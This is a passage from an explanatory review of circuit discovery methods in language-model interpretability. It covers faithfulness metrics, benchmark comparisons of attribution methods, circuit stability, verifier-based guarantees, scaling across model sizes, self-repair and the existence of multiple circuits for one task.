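Each interval contributes its width times the average height at its two ends. For method A, the CPR is 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.10. Method A's 50% circuit outperforms the model because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. This raises method A's CPR, but also its CMD, since the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CPR is suited to finding the parts of a model that help with a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on that task.

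Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half of the horizontal axis, while those with less than 1% take up a hundredth. The circuits that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B had less than 0.04% of the edges, below the smallest size in the benchmark. A method can therefore score well without finding a good circuit small enough for a person to read.

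### Which methods scored best?

Some of the CMD results were as follows:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 0.5B, IOI | Llama 8B, IOI | Llama 8B, ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
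| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG with gradients averaged between the two inputs had the best average scores on both CPR and CMD. Exact edge patching took too long on Gemma and Llama, and the learned mask needed too much memory. Node circuits did badly partly because Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, so each node uses up a large part of the permitted circuit size.

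Exact edge patching did very well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. On a model with a built-in indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, it scored 0.28 at distinguishing circuit edges from other edges, where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.44. The researchers had to use fewer prompts because the method took so long to run. It also misses joint effects because it tests one edge at a time.

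A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited new methods for the benchmark. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores instead of from scratch, then averaged the result with the scores of three EAP variants. On the private test set, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, the highest on the leaderboard at the time, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. The comparison covered IOI in GPT-2 small and two tasks in Qwen, so it doesn't show whether the combination helps in larger models.

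On IOI in GPT-2 small, the combined method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores can't describe the same circuits, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. Both results are possible because the method gives each edge a positive or negative score. Keeping the most positive edges produces circuits that outperform the model, while keeping the strongest edges of either sign produces circuits that closely match it. A researcher using the method has to choose between these two ways of selecting edges.

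### Where in the prompt a component acts

Most automated methods treat an edge as equally relevant at every token position, whereas the hand-found IOI circuit distinguishes between positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from ignoring position.

A method that adds an edge's scores across positions will discard an important edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, because the sum is zero. It can also rank an edge too high if the edge has a modest effect everywhere. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3, which outranks an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other. In GPT-2 small on IOI, preventing cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas using different subsets of the data replaced only 3.9%.

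Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores the links through which an attention head moves information between positions. For each link, it replaces one query, key or value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there.

Real prompts vary in length, so position 7 may hold a verb in one prompt and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. In the greater-than task, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span. The method adds up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts.

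A language model can write the schema, but it may group tokens that the studied model treats differently. For the greater-than task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put all four digits of the starting year in one span, which made small circuits less faithful. When the researchers also marked which tokens had the largest gradients, the schema separated the century from the last two digits, as the human-written schema did.

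On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, PEAP's circuits were as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, counting an edge once for each position where it appears. The advantage also held on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias test in Llama-3-8B. PEAP's main restriction is that every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, so sentences with different structures need separate circuits.

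### Would other prompts give the same circuit?

A circuit that is faithful on one set of prompts can change when the researcher draws another set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much each edge's effect varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an exact effect was often about half its mean. For EAP estimates it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise to the real variation between prompts.

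An average can be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But each edge must be either included in the circuit or left out, so small errors can change which edges near the threshold are included.

To test the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, with repeated prompts allowed, and running EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.56, which means about 72 shared edges for two circuits of 100 edges each. Newly generated datasets gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, although the paraphrasing test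 left out subject-verb agreement.

Circuits from GPT-2 small were more stable than those from the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama, changing the method's settings sometimes produced almost completely different circuits. On the greater-than task, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of the prompts. One of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the circuit most typical of all seven.

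The IOI results in the same model are harder to interpret. The circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so none was a good explanation. Their sizes also limit how much they can overlap. A 3-edge circuit and a 12-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.25, even if the larger contains the smaller. Part of the reported instability therefore comes from comparing tiny, inaccurate circuits.

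Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend repeating the search with different settings and corruptions. High overlap does not prove a circuit right, because a biased method can produce the same error on every sample.

Another approach is to look for whatever stays the same when the wording changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, do this with spectral circuit analysis, which ranks heads and MLP weight matrices without corrupted prompts:

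1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. For every example, average the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights over the paraphrases.
2. Split the gradients into blocks, with one block for the attention weights and one for the MLP weights in each layer.
3. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that contain 95% of the gradients' squared size.
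4. Score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how closely the block's gradients agree across examples.

Averaging in the first step weakens anything specific to one wording. The third step analyzes all the heads in a layer together, so it can detect a pattern spread over several of them. Rankings based only on the size or agreement of the gradients did much worse.

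Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where it performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the hand-found circuit, as did EAP-IG's. These comparisons measure how quickly the behaviour changes as the researchers patch the highest-ranked heads, but not whether a fresh sample of prompts would give the same ranking, which the bootstrap tests. The method also returns no edges, and computing its loss still requires a right and a wrong answer for each prompt.

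### What can a proof guarantee?

Even a large sample leaves most possible inputs untested. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove a bound on a network's output for every input in a continuous region. They offer two guarantees about a circuit:

- Input robustness: for every input within a chosen distance of the sample images, the circuit's output differs from the model's by no more than a tolerance δ.
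- Patching robustness: for each sample image, the difference stays within δ whichever values the nodes outside the circuit take, as long as some input in a chosen region produces those values.

To check input robustness, the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, a second input supplies the values of the nodes outside the circuit. The patching guarantee addresses the problem that Miller and colleagues found, because it covers a range of ablation values instead of one arbitrary choice.

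The experiments used small image classifiers, with a separate circuit for each of 100 batches of images. The table compares an ordinary search, which tests faithfulness only on sampled inputs, with a search that proves input robustness at every step. All circuits from the second search are robust by construction.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Ordinary search | Search with proofs | Average circuit size, ordinary and proved |
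|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 16 and 19 filters |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 13 and 16 neurons |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 29 and 30 filters |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 6 and 7 filters |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee was the extra computing time. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average ablation passed the test of patching robustness, though this was better than most of the ordinary circuits' results on input robustness.

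The two guarantees together can also make a circuit's minimality easier to prove. Adding a node, such as a negative name mover, can lower ordinary faithfulness. But if the patching region includes the whole input region and allows any mixture of values from different inputs, adding nodes never breaks the combined guarantee. A single greedy pass then finds a circuit from which no group of nodes can be removed without breaking that guarantee.

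Hadad and colleagues can also set a lower limit on the size of any such circuit. They look for small groups of nodes whose removal from the full network breaks the guarantee. Every valid circuit must contain at least one node from each of these groups. If the groups are {a} and {b, c}, for example, a circuit needs a and either b or c, so it has at least two nodes. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of this minimum size, which proves that no smaller circuit satisfies the guarantee.

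None of these guarantees covers a language model. The nodes in the networks were convolutional filters or individual neurons. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. Text would also need a different kind of input region, since most points close to a token's embedding don't correspond to any token.

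## Do circuits change as models get larger?

An exact search takes more compute in a larger model even if the circuit stays the same, so the extra compute doesn't show that the circuit has gained parts or become harder to explain. The Pythia series contains models of many sizes trained on the same data. Its 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers of 16 heads, so a search has to test the same edges in each. Any difference between their circuits must come from what the two models learned.

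### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies existing circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. The task was multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, which only the largest Chinchilla model could answer by letter. The 70B model scored 68%, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, so work on small models alone would have missed the circuit for this task.

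To avoid patching all 5,200 components, the researchers first calculated how much each one directly raises the right letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four letters. This takes only one run per prompt because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions if the final rescaling is held fixed. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a second prompt made the model give the second prompt's answer with most of its usual accuracy.

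These 45 components are only the end of the circuit, so the test would succeed even if the researchers had found none of the earlier parts. They found some heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token, but they call their evidence on the rest of the circuit preliminary. They did not study how the model determines which answer is right.

The clearest group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Their queries and keys could mean something like "the nth item in a list". To test this, the researchers compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions, which did no harm on ordinary questions, and then changed the prompts:

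| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C, D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of A, B, C, D | The model did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

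The explanation that the heads track an item's place in the list is partly right, but the heads also depend on the particular letters. If they tracked only place, the choice of letters would make no difference. This doesn't show that size made the circuit less clear, since several heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small also fit their descriptions only loosely. No smaller Chinchilla model could do the task, so the circuit couldn't be compared across Chinchilla model sizes.

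### The same algorithm with different heads

A comparison across sizes needs tasks that small models can do too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used IOI, the greater-than task, subject-verb agreement and the choice of "he" or "she" after a name. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring edges they found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

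The heads filling each role changed during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head in layer 11 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks didn't fall when this happened.

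The algorithm for IOI changed much less. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check three steps: from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the name movers and copy suppression heads (which lower the logits of repeated words) to the output. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the same target. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, once the circuit had formed, this ratio was stable and generally above 50%, and it was above 70% for the last step.

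The circuits differ in some ways between models. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads, but some larger models use them. In GPT-2 small, the copy suppression heads are the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's logit. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, so the similarity between models might not extend to those tasks.

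Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Each correlation is based on only a few model sizes, and some circuits grew and shrank considerably during training. The search method may also contribute to the correlation, since more edges are needed to reach 80% when they are ranked less accurately.

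A circuit can gain edges while taking up a smaller share of the model. On a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the share of edges that ACDC kept fell from about 31% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. If every head has separate query, key and value inputs, these shares correspond to roughly 1,100 and 7,000 edges. Pythia-1B is an exception to the trend, at 9.1%. It has only 16 layers of 8 heads, so its full graph has about 28,000 edges, compared with about 230,000 in the much smaller Pythia-410M. The size of the graph may explain the share better than the number of parameters does.

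### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

Some models use grouped query attention (GQA), in which heads share keys and values, instead of standard attention. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on this choice than on the number of parameters.

The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% damage to task performance. For factual recall, such as naming the capital of France, one test used the facts each model recalled correctly, and another used only the facts that all three models in the family recalled correctly.

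| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts each model knew | Facts shared by the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task, so its figure there means little.)

The table does not show circuits steadily spreading out as models grow. In Pythia, the count falls and then rises slightly for IOI, rises for induction, and falls sharply for the facts each model knew. The evidence that GQA causes the difference between the families is weaker.

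The ablation counts for Qwen and Pythia aren't directly comparable. Query heads in Qwen share keys and values, so one ablation disables a group of six or seven query heads, while in Pythia it disables only one. On IOI, Qwen's one ablation therefore disables more heads than Pythia's two to five. This difference can't explain most of the gap in factual recall, where Pythia usually needed dozens of ablations.

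Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every query head its own copy of the shared keys and values. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) did this for three GQA models while testing whether they could continue abstract patterns such as ABA. In Gemma 2-2B, copying the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying only the nine heads that retrieve the answer raised it to 18%. This circuit clearly depends on more than one or two heads, even though the model uses GQA.

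The number of ablations also measures how easily a task breaks, which can be very different from how many parts carry it out. If fifty heads form a chain in which each needs the one before, ablating any one of them breaks the task, so the count is one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head had the largest effect on both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for these two tasks share one set of keys and values, also in the first layer. These heads may do something that nearly all text requires. Venkatesh's control for IOI ablated a random head from the middle layers, which doesn't test this possibility. Measuring how much ablating the top heads harms ordinary text prediction would test it.

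Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating all the heads in the first layer (layer 0) reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest Qwen model, but by 97% and 93% in the other two. The most important head moved from layer 4 to layer 0. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but one model below the threshold and two above it can't show how abrupt the change is. The difference could also be ordinary variation between separately trained models. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of ablations for the smallest model, eight in one place and one in another.

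Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it. The factual recall tests also used different prompt formats for the two families.

A comparison within GQA models suggests that something else is involved. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six such models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?". In all four Qwen models, one or two heads in the middle or later layers seemed to create the signal for the answer, because the signal wasn't visible in the residual stream before their layer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal appeared before the layer of the most important head, so the researchers concluded that many components produce it together.

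Their patching scores support this conclusion for Gemma but not clearly for Llama. The two strongest heads scored 0.08 and 0.07 in Gemma, 0.23 and 0.09 in Llama, and 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The top head therefore stands out more in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B. Still, GQA alone doesn't seem to guarantee a concentrated circuit, and part of the pattern Venkatesh found may be specific to Qwen.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differ between families of models with about 1 billion parameters, and leaves open whether these differences persist above 70 billion. If they do, researchers can't assume that a circuit found in one large model exists in another from a different family. The answer would affect many models, since 96 of the 138 language models counted in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* use grouped-query attention (GQA) or a close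 relative.

### How large are the models that each method has reached?

Patching has been applied to very large models when the patched units are coarse, such as whole residual-stream vectors. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, patched these vectors in Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts were short stories in which two characters fill containers, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In the 70-billion-parameter model, replacing the last token's vector with one from another story between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer with a different drink from the original story, while doing so after layer 56 made it give the other story's answer. The model therefore seems to determine where the answer is in the story before retrieving the word itself.

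This experiment needs one patch per layer for each token position. That is 80 patches per position in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has about 17 million edges. The experiment shows where information is, but not which heads put it there.

*Experts*, another coarse unit, are alternative MLP blocks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested them by ablation in Command A+, which uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time, and found that most of their apparent specialisation disappeared in this test. At the other extreme, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) patched two sites together in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

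The table lists large published examples for each family of methods, though larger runs may exist.

| Method | Model and parameters | Year | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of the residual stream | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 2025 | whole vector at one layer and token |
| Ablation of experts | Command A+, 218 billion | 2026 | expert |
| Exact patching of components | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 2023 | head or MLP block |
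| Gradient estimates with some exact patches (Guided-AP) | Qwen3, 32 billion | 2026 | neuron |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | CodeLlama, 13 billion | 2024 | edge |
| Joint patching | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2026 | pair of sites |
| Gradient scores for edges (EAP-IG) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2025 | edge |
| Path patching | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2026 | path between heads, or from a head to a neuron |
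| Information flow routes | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2024 | edge |
| ACDC | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2026 | edge |

No edge search in the table used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The two 2026 examples that used larger models tested neurons and experts.

The largest open models now have around a trillion parameters, 2.5 times as many as the largest Llama model in the table and about 77 times as many as CodeLlama-13B. The compute for an exact edge sweep grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so going from 13 billion parameters to a trillion would multiply it by about 6,000. The increase would be smaller for a model that uses only some of its experts at a time. Even recording internal values is difficult at this size. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives the example of 3 billion tokens, which would take about a year to process at 100 tokens per second. To record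 the values, it had to adapt software built for serving models to users.

The size gap between these models and leading commercial models is harder to state, because developers often keep their parameter counts secret. Anthropic has traced computations in some of its production models with attribution graphs, which use learned features in place of heads and MLP blocks.

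## Why can one task have several circuits?

Even in a small model, two searches for the same task can return different circuits. One reason is that the effect of patching a node depends on the state of the other nodes, as two toy cases show.

Suppose a metric depends on two nodes, a and b, which both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the metric is the larger of the two values, either node is enough to produce the behaviour. If it is the smaller, the behaviour needs both.

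| Direction and metric | Patch a | Patch b | Patch both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Noising, smaller of a and b | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Denoising, larger of a and b | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Denoising, smaller of a and b | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The interaction is the effect of patching both nodes minus the sum of their separate effects. If a and b are the clean values and a′ and b′ the corrupted ones, the formula is:

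- interaction = M(a′, b′) − M(a′, b) − M(a, b′) + M(a, b)

Swapping the clean and corrupted values doesn't change this formula, so the interaction is the same for noising and denoising. The separate effects differ between the two, which is why noising and denoising sweeps miss different nodes.

Running both the noising and denoising sweeps gives a hint of the interaction without patching any pairs. In the first toy case, noising a causes a drop of 0 and denoising it causes a gain of 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. In the second, the drop is 1 and the gain is 0, so the interaction is +1. In a real model, the difference equals the interaction between the node and everything else that differs between the two prompts. It doesn't show which other nodes are involved, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

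### The cross terms

For n nodes, let δᵢ be the change that a patch makes to node i, and let Hᵢⱼ be the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to nodes i and j. A Taylor expansion then gives:

- joint effect = sum of the single effects + sum over all pairs i < j of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms

The functions ab and a + b − ab are smooth versions of the toy cases, since they equal the smaller and the larger of a and b, respectively, when both are 0 or 1. Their mixed second derivatives are +1 and −1. Noising changes each node by −1, so the cross terms are +1 and −1, the same as the interactions in the table.

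Zhang and Wang say that calculating all the cross terms takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. In principle, it could take on the order of n, because a single product can return one node's cross terms with all the others. The program would still have to calculate about n²/2 terms.

Testing every pair of nodes can still miss a backup. If any one of three nodes is enough for the task, noising one or two of them has no effect, so their individual effects and pairwise interactions are all zero. An effect appears only when all three are noised together.

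### Backup heads and self-repair

The IOI circuit contains this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. Someone who stopped the ablation study there would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this behaviour its best-known name, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The more general term is self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has ablated. The paper uses a small model to distinguish self-repair from a similar-looking effect. In this model, an input u sets a component x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the contribution of a later component.

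| Case | f normally | f after setting x to 0 | y normally | y after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, f = −x | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

With both erasure and self-repair, ablating x has no effect on y, and f rises by u. The change in the later component therefore can't distinguish them. They differ in the normal run, where erasure removes x's contribution and self-repair leaves it intact. Rescaling of the residual stream can also produce a similar effect without any backup component.

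Partial erasure is common in recent models even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote.

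Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also removes the next layer's correction, so the measured effect can understate the layer's contribution. GPT-2 has backup heads but showed no such correction between layers, so the two don't always occur together.

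### Repeated searches in GPT-2 small

Backup heads do little until an ablation activates them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model also has several circuits for the same task during normal operation. They trained edge masks on GPT-2 small with DiscoGP, which sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges.

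For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name higher on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined 2,351. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of grammar, the paired circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and all were more than 91% accurate. The two IOI circuits overlapped much more in their nodes (64.2%), so they use many of the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently.

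Chen and colleagues then ran the IOI search 20 times, with and without the penalty:

| Result of 20 searches | Different random starts only | With penalty on reused edges |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

They take the tiny number of edges in the last row as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is a strict test. An edge that each search had a 90% chance of finding would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. The circuits also overlap far more than random sets of the same size, which would almost never share an edge across all 20 and would together cover about 14,300 edges, about twice as many as the searches with the penalty did.

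### Three edges that almost solve the task

Eleven edges survived all the searches with the penalty. With everything else set to zero, they were enough for the model to predict the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested subsets of these edges and found a circuit of just three, with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the logits.

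This head is one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, which normally attend to the right name and lower its logit. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the prompt, so it can't favour any position. The circuit may therefore find the answer by a shortcut, with the head lowering each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so Mary would end up with the higher logit.

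Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else running:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The edges interact very strongly. If the effects of removing two edges simply added up, the fall would be about 0.3 percentage points, but it is more than 68. The three edges form a single chain, and removing any one of them already breaks it, so the damage from removing a second edge must come from other paths that use the same edges. The three single effects and three pairwise interactions add up to a fall of 205 points, but removing all three edges causes a fall of 69, so there is also a large three-way interaction.

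When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, they found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the prompts by whether the repeated name comes second in the opening clause ("Mary and John … John") or first ("Mary and John … Mary"), they found accurate circuits without the three edges for each half. The edges therefore looked indispensable partly because the usual IOI dataset mixes these two kinds of prompt.

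### A loose metric allows more circuits

Accuracy here means only that the right name is more probable than the wrong one. Many circuits can pass this test even if their other outputs differ. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when the training objective was the KL divergence from the full model, which covers every token in the vocabulary. The lowest overlap fell to 6.4% when the objective covered only the task's answer.

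Their mathematical argument for multiple circuits also depends on how much the metric measures. It has three steps:

1. Assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the outputs on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Round each output to a limited number of levels. If there are more circuits than possible combinations of rounded outputs, at least two circuits must share a combination.
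3. If the outputs change by less than half the gap between the best and second-best answers, the model's answer stays the same.

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits of 1,000 edges. Even with ten levels per output, the second step guarantees a match only if the researcher measures fewer than about 1,940 numbers in total. One logit difference on each of 1,000 prompts is within this limit, but a single prompt's logits for the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 numbers, far exceed it. Two circuits that match each other may also both differ from the full model. The proof assumes this does not happen, so the stronger evidence for multiple circuits is experimental.

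### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges do different things. In its copying task, a Pythia model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a fifth condition as a control, which mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate datasets for each condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

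Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which suggested that the model might have special edges for rare or common tokens. To test this, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Measurement | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
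|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a band | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Overlap between bands | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy gained on the same band | 30 points | 45 points | 76 points |
| Accuracy gained on other bands | 28 points | 43 points | 73 points |
| Accuracy gained from random edges | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |

The edges supposedly special to one band helped other bands almost as much. Only 1% of them appeared in all three searches for their band. The edges seem to have been interchangeable, and small differences between the datasets were enough to change which ones ACDC kept.

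The study also shows that counting only the edges found in all five conditions understates how much the circuits share, because individual searches often missed parts of a common core. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

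A patching experiment that didn't depend on the circuits led to the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the residual stream vector at the last position with the vector from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

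A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found different edges with broadly interchangeable effects. In both tasks, the prompts followed the same rule and differed only in how common their tokens were, so the result may not apply to prompts that differ in structure.

### Different computations in one dataset

The opposite mistake is to find a single circuit and miss that it contains several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition with entity binding (for example, naming the object in box D after a list of boxes and their contents). They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

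| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

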